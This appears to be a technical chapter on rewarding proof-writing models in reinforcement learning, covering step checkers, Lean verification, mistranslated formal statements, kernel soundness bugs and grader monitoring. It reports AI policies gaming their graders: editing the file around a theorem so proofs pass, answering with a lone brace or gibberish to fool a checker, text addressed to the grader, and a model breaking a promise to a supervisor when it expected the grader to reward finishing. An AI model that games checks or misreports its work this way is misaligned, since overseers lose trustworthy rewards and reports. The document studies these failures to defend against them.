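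Chen and colleagues caution that the formal records may not cover all of the written reasoning. In step 3 of the proof about p² − 1, for example, the written reason is false, but the conclusion that p² − 1 is divisible by 8 does follow from p being odd. A prover given only that premise and conclusion would accept the step.

### Valid steps that do not make a proof

A proof can also fail when every written step is valid. Suppose a policy is asked to prove that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p > 3, but it considers only primes of the form p = 6k + 1. Then p² − 1 = 12k(3k + 1), and k(3k + 1) is always even, so 24 divides p² − 1. The argument is correct for 7, 13 and 19 but doesn't cover 5, 11 or 17. A step checker will find no false step unless the policy claims at the end to have covered every prime.

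Models can fail to detect even a missing conclusion. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues print a proof that is supposed to show that a sum of quadratics has two distinct zeros, but it proves an inequality, introduces a symbol in step 19 and stops. All four commercial models they tested accepted every step. The researchers label the last step of an unfinished proof incorrect, and a version of their verifier with longer training flagged that step.

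Some systems check the conclusion separately. Chen and colleagues require the final step to match the statement the policy had to settle. Barkallah and colleagues first checked whether the theorem in each First Proof submission was the assigned one. Neither check catches a numerical search, such as the bisection described earlier, used in place of a required derivation, because the steps and the conclusion may both be right.

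### When step scores help

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, step checkers often beat whole-solution scores for choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search, provided the step labels are reliable. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a policy can exploit noisy step scores. Step checks are also useful for revising a proof, because they can show which step to change.

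Having the checker examine each step may matter more than rewarding each step. Rahman and colleagues trained a checker to explain its judgment of every step before giving a verdict, and used only the verdict as the reward. The policy averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 44.1% when the checker labelled steps without explaining them and 43.9% when the reward was based on the answer.

Their most successful use of step labels still based the reward on the verdict. A solution's advantage goes only to the steps marked correct if it is positive, and only to the steps marked false if it is negative. For the proof about p² − 1, training would discourage step 3 and leave the other four alone. The method raised the average on three tests from 41.1% to 44.0%, but without a penalty on the number of steps, it also led to padding.

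The same rule gives no penalty to a rejected proof in which the checker marks no step false. The proof that covers only primes of the form 6k + 1 would go unpenalized, even if it were correctly rejected. A trainer can prevent this by applying the negative advantage to the whole text of any rejected proof with no step marked false. The verdict must then come from a grader that looks for missing cases, and a rubric can help by listing the required cases in advance.

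## Having a proof assistant check the proof

A proof assistant does not accept a proof with a missing case. In Lean, the argument that covers only primes of the form 6k + 1 would leave the other primes as an unproved goal, so the check would fail. A policy can write its proofs directly in Lean and receive a reward of 1 if Lean accepts them and 0 otherwise. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewards "cheap, scalable, and perfectly accurate". They are almost perfectly accurate about whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not be the theorem the trainer had in mind.

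### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean proof begins with the formal statement as its goal. The author writes commands called tactics, each of which settles a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. Lean turns these tactics into a complete logical argument, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms.

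Those axioms are fairly conventional. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) cites a translation of a closely related logic into ordinary set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. Proofs can also use Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

Lean's guarantee applies to the statement exactly as Lean interprets it, including every definition the statement depends on. A policy can earn the reward without proving the intended theorem if the statement mistranslates the problem, the policy can change the file around the statement, or the checking program accepts an invalid proof.

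### Statements that are too easy to prove

For every whole number n ≥ 1, there is a prime p that is greater than n and at most 2n. This is a real theorem, and its proof takes some work. A correct formal statement has this structure:

$$\forall n \ge 1\ \ \exists p:\quad p \text{ is prime} \ \land\ n < p \le 2n$$

A translator could easily write this instead:

$$\forall n \ge 1\ \ \exists p:\quad p \text{ is prime} \ \Rightarrow\ n < p \le 2n$$

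The only difference is that "and" has become "implies". The second version asks for a number p such that, *if* p is prime, it lies between n and 2n. The number 4 always works, because 4 is not prime and an implication with a false condition counts as true. Lean would correctly accept this proof, and the policy would earn full reward without showing anything about primes.

A mistranslation can also make a statement false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the code as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it.

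The false statement does less harm in training than the statement about primes. Every attempt to prove the false statement fails, so the policy learns nothing from it, but an empty proof of the statement about primes would earn reward. A trainer who keeps only statements that some model has proved will discard the false statement and keep the one about primes.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model from Meituan's LongCat team. The team removes a statement once the model proves it on every attempt in two or more successive rounds. They did this for efficiency, but the rule should also remove most trivially true statements.

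### Testing whether the statement matches the problem

People who know Lean can usually check a short statement by reading it. Many research statements are longer because Mathlib lacks some of the definitions they need. According to Xena, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

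The post argues that the best evidence for this statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for mistakes that would make the theorem false, such as accidentally leaving a group out of the list, because the proof should then fail. But if the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, the proof would still work with an extra entry. A proof is also no evidence against the mistake in the statement about primes, because that mistake made the statement easier to prove.

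A language model can compare the formal statement with the original problem at much lower cost. In LongCat's pipeline, Lean first checks that the statement is well formed, using a placeholder for the missing proof, and a model then judges whether the meaning is the same. On PutnamBench, a set of university contest problems, at least one of the LongCat model's eight translations passed both tests for 89.9% of the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 93.5%, also without feedback from the tools. When the LongCat model could use that feedback to revise its translations, it reached 98.1%.

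These figures probably overstate how many translations were faithful. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one bad translation in ten, and its mistakes are independent. If all eight translations of a problem are bad, there is a 57% chance that it accepts at least one. The model with tool feedback also revised its translations to satisfy the same kind of judge that scored them.

A third method is to translate the problem twice, independently, and have Lean check a proof that the two statements are equivalent. This catches some differences that a reader would miss. But any two true statements are equivalent, so a strong prover can establish the equivalence by proving each one separately. The correct statement about primes and the empty one would pass this test if the prover could cite the theorem from a library. The prover should therefore be restricted to elementary steps, such as rearranging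 conditions and unfolding definitions, although some faithful translations will then fail because proving their equivalence takes more than these steps.

Mistakes are common enough to matter even in benchmarks that specialists maintain. The specialists who prepared the Hard Mode problems described earlier corrected about 35 of 393 statements, or 9%. The LongCat team found official benchmark statements that did not match their problems and replaced them with its own model's translations. The replacements may improve the benchmark, but they make new scores harder to compare with older ones.

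In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) studied how well people translate mathematics into Lean. Seven participants each received six problems with written proofs. They worked on three alone and three with any AI tools they liked. A translation counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Access to AI tools raised the probability of a correct translation by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. It had no significant effect on the time taken.

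There was one problem that no participant solved, with or without AI. The participant who relied most on AI had little experience of Lean or mathematics and solved only one problem. The study is small and predates current coding agents, so its success rates are out of date. Its marking rule is still a good one for trainers, because a proof that Lean accepts is no use if the statement is wrong. But the rule gives one mark for the statement and proof together, so the marks don't show how often the statement was wrong.

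### Changing the file around the theorem

Even a faithful theorem statement can change meaning if the policy controls the rest of the file. Lean interprets a theorem using the definitions, notation and settings that come before it, so changing those can change what the theorem means without changing its text. The policy might also add an unproved assumption as an axiom.

This happened while the LongCat team was training its model. Near step 80 of reinforcement learning, the pass rate surged. The policy could edit the theorem's context, and the reward had reinforced edits that let its proofs pass. The team then examined 1,024 proofs from the exploiting model and compared them with proofs written after the repair:

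| Check | Exploiting model | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the code (syntax check) | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The theorem matches the one assigned (statement check) | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Stricter inspection | 27.9% | 48.7% |

About 70% of the exploiting model's proofs passed the statement check but failed the stricter inspection. After the repair, the model's output improved by about three quarters on the strictest measure, although it looks much worse in the first two rows.

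The repair used what the team calls legality detection. A parser converts the assigned statement and the submitted proof into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code. It then compares the trees strictly to catch altered theorems, special compilation settings and axioms added by the model. About a fifth of the later proofs still passed the statement check but failed the inspection. Some of these may be new exploits, and others may be valid proofs with harmless additions that a strict rule rejects.

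As a second layer, the statement check lowered the exploiting model's pass rate by only 0.3 points, because it examined the theorem while the model was changing the context. Adding a layer helps if it inspects something that the model can change and the existing layers don't check. The number of layers matters much less, just as repeated readings by one verifier added little to the first reading.

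These edits were more dangerous than a memorized answer because, like some other shortcuts, they worked across many problems. Nearly every attempt also passed, so the reward did little to push the policy back toward real proofs.

Keeping the theorem outside the policy's control is safer. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by Leonardo de Moura, describes Comparator, a program that checks Lean proofs. The trainer writes a challenge file with placeholders, the policy submits a solution that fills them in, and Comparator checks the solution against the challenge. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization uses Comparator and also has people review each new problem, which can catch mistakes in the statement. If a placeholder stands for an answer as well as a proof, the trainer still has to rule out answers that just restate the question.

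### Errors in the checking program

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. De Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. Another researcher reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. The developers produced a fix within an hour of the report.

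The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and says he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But nanoda did contain the check that Lean's kernel lacked. It accepted the disproof only in a week-old version, because of a separate bug that its developers had already fixed. Using a second kernel is therefore still worthwhile, provided the trainer keeps both up to date.

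Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of consistency, so it cannot accept a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that bugs could remain in the compiler and supporting software used to build it. The developers also wrote a version in Rust because the same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so running time is a poor reason to skip a second check.

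It is unclear how often a policy would exploit a kernel bug without being told to. Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent do this unless someone asked it to. But the agents he has seen may not have trained for long against a single vulnerable kernel. The LongCat policy doesn't settle the question either, because it could cheat more easily through the surrounding file. A trainer should secure the file first and then check the accepted proofs with several kernels.

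### When the policy writes in ordinary language

Most of the graders in earlier sections read ordinary mathematical prose. A trainer could try to check prose proofs in Lean by having another model translate each one and rewarding the policy if the translation passes. But even when the formal statement is perfect, the translator may repair a flawed proof, and the policy would then be rewarded for an invalid derivation.

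The flawed proof about four positive numbers in the section on rubrics relies on the false claim that their product is at most 16, but the theorem itself is true. If Lean rejects the false step, a capable translator might write the correct two-case argument instead. Lean would accept that argument, and the policy would receive full reward for the flawed text.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this gap undermines many claims that Lean has verified a written proof. One example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They say that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, which is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether it is true. But the mismatch would matter to a trainer who is rewarding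 the written proof, because Lean would not have checked that proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in every case. This worst-case result rules out a translator that is always faithful, but it doesn't estimate how often translators fail on clearly written contest proofs. A trainer can measure that by asking people to compare a sample of translations with the originals, step by step. Starting with deliberately flawed proofs would be especially informative, because the translator must have repaired any that pass. The Lean-labelled proofs used to train step checkers avoided some of this problem, because the model that wrote them got no feedback from Lean.

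### Credit for part of a formal proof

Under a pass-or-fail reward, a proof that fails at its last tactic scores the same as nonsense. But Lean also reports where each error occurs, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses this to score individual tactics.

Let g be 1 if the whole proof passes and 0 otherwise. Every tactic in a proof that passes scores 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error scores d₁, while the tactic with the error and everything after it score d₂. The advantage of a token is then

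$$A = \frac{g - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)} + \mathbf{1}_{\text{first}}\,\big(\varphi - \text{mean}(g)\big)$$

Here φ is the tactic's score, and the second term applies only to the tactic's first token. The averages are over the group of attempts at the same theorem. The table shows the results for groups of four, using the illustrative values d₁ = 0.5 and d₂ = 0. When all four attempts fail, the first term is zero.

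| Token | One attempt of four passes | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic in the proof that passes | +2.48 | None |
| First token of a tactic before the error | −0.33 | +0.50 |
| First token of the failing tactic or a later one | −0.83 | 0 |
| Any other token in a failed proof | −0.58 | 0 |

The last column shows the main benefit of the tactic scores. A pass-or-fail reward would be zero throughout, but the tactic scores still encourage the part of each attempt that Lean accepted. When one attempt passes, the scores discourage sound tactics in the failed attempts less than faulty tactics.

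A proof assistant accepts a tactic if it is locally valid, even when it brings the proof no closer to completion. With these illustrative values, a policy could therefore earn credit on impossible theorems by writing harmless tactics before it fails, which resembles the padding that appeared with other step rewards. Under the rule for errors, if a proof splits into two independent cases and fails in the first, a correct treatment of the second still gets the lower score. Kim and Yun justify this by noting that the policy wrote the later tactics after an invalid beginning.

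Kim and Yun tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter provers, with up to 64 attempts per problem. The first, STP-Lean, improved from 56.7% to 59.2% of problems proved on MiniF2F, a set of contest problems, but fell from 19.1% to 19.0% on the university-level ProofNet set. The second improved from 57.2% to 57.8% on MiniF2F and from 17.7% to 18.5% on ProofNet. These comparisons are with the provers before the additional training, so they do not isolate the effect of the tactic scores. Kim and Yun report that the method also beat training on pass-or-fail rewards in most settings. The gains are modest, but the method does not need a separately trained step checker.

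A language model could instead judge how promising a failed proof is. Ulusan and colleagues built 250 pairs, each with a valid Lean proof and an invalid attempt at the same theorem, and asked models to score them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the valid proof the higher score in 70.1% of pairs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which was trained to write Lean proofs, did so in 13.7%. Ties count as failures, so this low figure does not necessarily mean that the model preferred invalid proofs.

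Lean can already distinguish the two members of each pair. Training would need a judge that can rank two incomplete proofs by how much useful work each contains, which the benchmark does not test. The benchmark's results are mainly a reason not to give a model's rating more weight than Lean's check.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

By late 2026, AI developers were using formal checking as part of publishing research mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. The company estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the release's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

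OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected statements. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, according to Xena.

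This is only weak evidence that formal checking prevents such errors. Two of the manuscripts inherited the problem from the third, so there was only one independent mistake. About 55% of all the manuscripts had no Lean code, so that mistake was more likely than not to fall among them even if formal checking made no difference. A better argument is that a sign error that breaks a derivation also breaks its formal version, which Lean's kernel will then reject.

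However, attaching Lean code to a manuscript does not guarantee that the code proves its main theorem. Xena found that around 38 of the 290 theorems in the release that came with code (13%) had code that did not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Xena expects the remaining checks to succeed but notes that nobody had yet done them systematically. If a trainer rewarded a policy for attaching any Lean file that compiles, these partial results would earn the same reward as complete ones.

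### Cost and reach

Formal proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. In 2026, an AI system at Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that this completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize. Individuals can now take on smaller projects. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model.

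Checking a very large proof still takes powerful hardware. The Xena post describes an examination of the Fermat proof, done at Anthropic's request, that ran out of memory on the reviewer's own computer and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Training involves much shorter proofs but far more of them. Kim and Yun stopped each Lean check after 15 seconds, which prevents slow checks from delaying training but gives a valid proof no credit if Lean needs longer.

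Contest mathematics suits this kind of reward well because the statements are short and Mathlib has most of the definitions. The LongCat model proved 41.5% of PutnamBench with up to 220 attempts per problem, and its report lists 87.9% for Seed-Prover 1.5, a closed system. Research mathematics is now reachable too. In November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

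The harder limit is the supply of trustworthy definitions. Problems for Lean's leaderboard should mostly need definitions already in Mathlib, with perhaps a page of additional setup. AI can write the missing definitions quickly, but *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that formalizing everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage if done badly. A wrong definition in a shared library would affect every training problem that used it. In fields where nobody has checked the definitions, a trainer has to pay experts to read them or rely on graders that read informal proofs.

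## Keeping the policy from gaming its grader

Graders that read informal proofs make mistakes, and training a policy against a grader is an efficient way to find them, because each invalid proof that passes makes the policy more likely to write similar ones. A grader can therefore do well when tested on proofs collected beforehand and still perform badly on the proofs the policy writes during training.

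### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose 1% of a policy's attempts at hard theorems are valid proofs. The grader accepts all of them, but it also accepts the 2% of invalid proofs relying on invented lemmas that sound like real ones. It rejects the rest, so its verdicts are right 98% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training triples the probability of each accepted attempt relative to a rejected one.

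| Rounds of training | Valid proofs | Invalid proofs accepted | Pass rate | Grader's verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 8.4% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 14.4% | 21.7% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 30.1% | 45.3% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 23.9% | 47.4% | 71.3% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 29.6% | 58.6% | 88.2% | 41.4% |

The grader doesn't change, but its accuracy falls because the policy comes to write mostly the kind of proof the grader misjudges. The share of invalid proofs that contain an invented lemma rises from 2% to 83%. The policy also improves, with valid proofs rising from 1% to 30% of its output, which makes the problem easier to miss.

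The damage depends on how rare valid proofs are at the start. If 30% of attempts are valid, proofs with invented lemmas level off at less than 5%. But an invented lemma can support a proof of almost anything, so a policy that learns to invent them on hard problems may do so on easy ones too. If the grader also rejects a fifth of valid proofs at random, the share of invalid proofs grows every round and overtakes the share of valid ones after 22 rounds, even on the easier problem. Making a grader stricter can therefore increase the policy's use of any loophole that remains.

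### A more accurate checker that failed in training

*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of failure in a simpler setting, where graders compare a final answer with a stored one and do not read proofs. The paper found that rule-based graders usually err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. This error becomes more common as models get stronger, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers.

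To recover those answers, Huang and colleagues added a small language model that rechecks whatever the program rejects. They tried an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, a copy fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o, and general-verifier, a checker trained by another team. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with each combination of program and language model. The middle columns show how well the language models judged a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected.

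| Model that rechecks rejected answers | Right answers it recognized | Share of its acceptances that were correct | Policy's best average on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 55.1 |
| Untrained | 49% | 68% | 58.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 62% | 73% | 58.1 |
| general-verifier | 86% | 90% | 57.8 |

At each saved checkpoint, GPT-4o also graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. Its scores stayed close to the training reward when the program worked alone or with the untrained model. With the fine-tuned model, the training reward surged after about 450 updates, but GPT-4o's scores did not. The policy's accuracy on the tests fell, and training eventually collapsed. The 58.1 in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the collapse.

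The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with a long string of gibberish. In one case, the stored answer was 0.3 and the policy answered with only the brace. The fine-tuned checker filled in the missing number itself: it treated the brace as a set containing only 0.3, and that set as equivalent to the number.

Huang and colleagues then wrote 13 kinds of fake answer and tried them on about 471 problems. The table shows how often five of these kinds fooled three checkers. The last checker, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without writing any reasoning.

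| Fake answer | Untrained | Fine-tuned | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opening claim that the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| A claim to have checked the answer step by step | 25.5% | 27.6% | 1.1% |
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% | 0.2% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Instructions aimed at the checker | 5.3% | 16.1% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning halved the success rate of prepared gibberish, yet gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy used against the fine-tuned model. Prepared samples show how often typical gibberish works, but a policy in training can keep producing variants until some work. So although xVerify's resistance to these samples is encouraging, it does not show that xVerify would resist a policy trained against it, and none of the reported training runs used it. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, reward models that output only a score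 often struggle with unfamiliar problems and formats, and a reward model's accuracy may not predict its usefulness in reinforcement learning.

The study shows that a checker can fail during training even when it is given the right answer. Because only one run collapsed, the study does not establish that fine-tuning a checker usually makes it less safe. A proof grader has a harder task and much more text to misread. Format checks can block a lone brace but not a confidently stated false lemma.

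### Making one signal depend on another

One defense is to let the quality of the reasoning count only if the response is correct. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, used this rule on problems with three linked parts, the last of which usually asks for a proof. During training, the policy sees solutions to the earlier parts as hints. A judge model, o3-mini, decides whether the response is correct (c is 1 or 0) and rates its reasoning from 1 to 5 (p). The reward is

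$$s = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\, p/4) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct response therefore earns a reward between 0.7 and 1, and a wrong one earns 0 however well it reads. Tu and colleagues compared this hard gate with a soft gate, which lets wrong responses earn some reward, and with a plain weighted sum of the two scores.

| Rule | Wrong responses with a reasoning score of 3 or more | Accuracy on the test problems |
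|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 0% | 45.7% |
| Soft gate | 18.7% | 41.3% |
| No gate | 34.2% | 39.1% |

The gate matters especially here because training compared only two responses at a time. In a group of two, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference in reward. Without a gate, when both responses are wrong, GRPO reinforces the more fluent one as strongly as it would a correct response paired with a wrong one. With the hard gate, both get 0, and the pair has no effect.

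The evidence for the gate is thin. The test set has 46 problems, so the 6.5-point difference between the hard gate and no gate amounts to three problems. The judge's instructions also capped the reasoning score for wrong responses at 3, so a "high" score in the table is the maximum allowed.

A gate works best when it compares the response with a stored answer, because good writing cannot influence that comparison. The proof problems had no stored answers, so Tu and colleagues had o3-mini judge each proof against a human-written solution. It gave both the gate decision and the reasoning score in the same reply. This gate still withholds reward from proofs that the judge recognizes as wrong, but it doesn't help when the judge is mistaken, and it would change nothing in the invented-lemma example.

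A trainer can catch some flawed proofs by testing their intermediate claims and withholding the reward if a test refutes one, however convincing the rest of the proof looks. For example, the flawed proof about four positive numbers in the section on rubrics claims that their product is at most 16. A program could refute this by trying 17, 1, 1 and 1, which satisfy the condition but have a product of 17. Such tests work only for claims with cases that a program can calculate, and they do not catch a true claim that the proof fails to justify.

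Comparing two attempts may also be harder to game than scoring each one separately. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the policy learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established, which is close to asserting an unproved lemma. Having the judge choose between two investigations of the same model worked better. To keep false alarms rare, they also had to include models without hidden behaviors. For proofs, the equivalent would be including some false statements and rewarding the policy for not claiming to prove them. Rosu and Wang did not test this on mathematics, and a comparison cannot expose a trick that both attempts use.

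### Watching the run

Trainers should keep some checks out of any reward they choose. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A monitor that works early in training may therefore miss cheating later. Their method confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. It prevented even some cheating that the monitors had missed, but only in small models with simple monitors.

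At every checkpoint, a held-out grader from another model family should score the same sample of proofs as the training grader. One grader may always be stricter, so the warning sign is a widening gap between their scores. Tu and colleagues made a similar comparison after training. Their own judge, o3-mini, marked 16 of 46 problems correct for the policy trained with hints and 9 for the baseline. The counts were 14 and 8 with GPT-4o, and 13 and 7 with DeepSeek-R1. The gain shrank only from seven problems to six, so little of it depended on using o3-mini as the judge. Graders from different families can still make the same mistake, as the outside jury and the verifier did on two problems in the 2026 olympiad.

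Mathematicians should read proofs that received high rewards, because those are the ones training reinforces. In the invented-lemma example, a mathematician who read ten proofs chosen at random before training would miss the trick 82% of the time. But two thirds of the accepted proofs use it, so reading ten of those would almost certainly reveal it. If only 2% of accepted proofs used a trick, a mathematician would have to read about 150 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it.

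**Jumps in the pass rate.** If the pass rate rises suddenly, the run should be paused until someone has read the new proofs. Such a jump led to the discovery of the altered files in the training of LongCat-Flash-Prover. Gaming can also grow slowly. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In such cases, Verma recommends first checking each component of the reward, then auditing the model's behavior.

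The trainer can track the average length of proofs, phrases that recur across unrelated problems, and text addressed to the grader. A change in any of these is a reason to read some proofs, but it is not by itself evidence of gaming. In one comparison by Tu and colleagues, solutions to AIME problems averaged 1,089 tokens after training with hints and 598 after ordinary training, and accuracy on the 2024 contest was also higher with hints, at 22% against 15%.

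An expert can test the grader by removing a case from a valid proof, or inserting a false lemma, and checking whether the grader catches the flaw. These flawed proofs have to change during the run, because a grader that hasn't been retrained will keep giving much the same verdicts on the old ones even while the policy is exploiting it. The best ones to use are the policy's own recent proofs that an expert has found valid, with a flaw added.

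**Retraining the grader.** When the policy finds a trick that fools the grader, experts can label recent proofs that use it and add them to the grader's training data, much as DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier learned from new proofs while its policy improved. The new data should include valid proofs in the same style, or the grader may learn to reject the style instead of the flaw. Retraining helps even if the grader still misses some cases. For example, if the grader learned to catch 19 of every 20 proofs with invented lemmas before the run began, such proofs would make up 9% of those accepted instead of 66%.

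After retraining the grader, the trainer should test it on known tricks and on recent proofs held out from its training data, since the checker that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned became more accurate but also easier to fool in most of the ways shown above. The trainer should also return the policy to a checkpoint from before the trick spread, because if every attempt at a problem uses the trick, the repaired grader will reject them all and GRPO will have nothing to reinforce.

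### When the policy learns what graders want

Retraining can remove a particular trick, but a policy might learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect from behavior because a reward-seeking policy does good work whenever it expects the grader to reward good work.

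Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They took checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred one code style while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then followed the preference its documents gave the grader more often than the other copy did, the model was acting on its beliefs about the grader.

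This difference, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during training. Differences between other pairs of authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
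|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it less honest. It became much more honest, however, when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

These experiments show that, during reinforcement learning, a model can become more sensitive to what a grader rewards, but they include no proofs and cover only one company's training run. In the December blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 also took no shortcuts in the logic-puzzle tests described earlier. Rewarding checkable answers therefore does not inevitably produce reward-seeking, though nobody has shown which difference between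 the two models explains the different results.

Variety in the training problems may partly explain why a policy learns to game its grader. *Physics of RL*, which studies a simple mathematical model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real models. The mix of problems may be one such pressure, since a narrow trick earns reward only on the few theorems it fits, while working out what the grader checks can earn reward on every problem.

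That argument applies equally to valid reasoning, which also works across many theorems. A varied problem set should therefore discourage narrow tricks, but it cannot by itself distinguish a policy that proves theorems from one that only satisfies graders. The framework explains how a trait spreads, but it does not measure how often training on proofs produces either kind of policy.

A trainer could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to test whether a proof-writing policy's rigor depends partly on what it has learned about how its proofs are graded. One copy of the policy would read documents describing a grader that checks every case, and another would read about a grader that checks only the overall structure. Both would then prove the same theorems, and mathematicians would mark the gaps without knowing which copy wrote each proof. If the second copy left out more cases, the policy's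 rigor would depend partly on what it had read about the grader.

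## Auditing what a finished model's score is worth

Mathematicians can mark a finished model's solutions in the same way, even if they know nothing about its training. Most published scores still count right answers, so an auditor has to find out how many of those answers have valid derivations.

### From accuracy to derivation-adjusted accuracy

Accuracy is the share of problems that a model answers correctly. The shortcut share is the share of those right answers that it reached by a shortcut. Ren and colleagues combine the two into derivation-adjusted accuracy, which is the share of all problems with a right answer and no shortcut:

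$$\text{adjusted accuracy} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{shortcut share})$$

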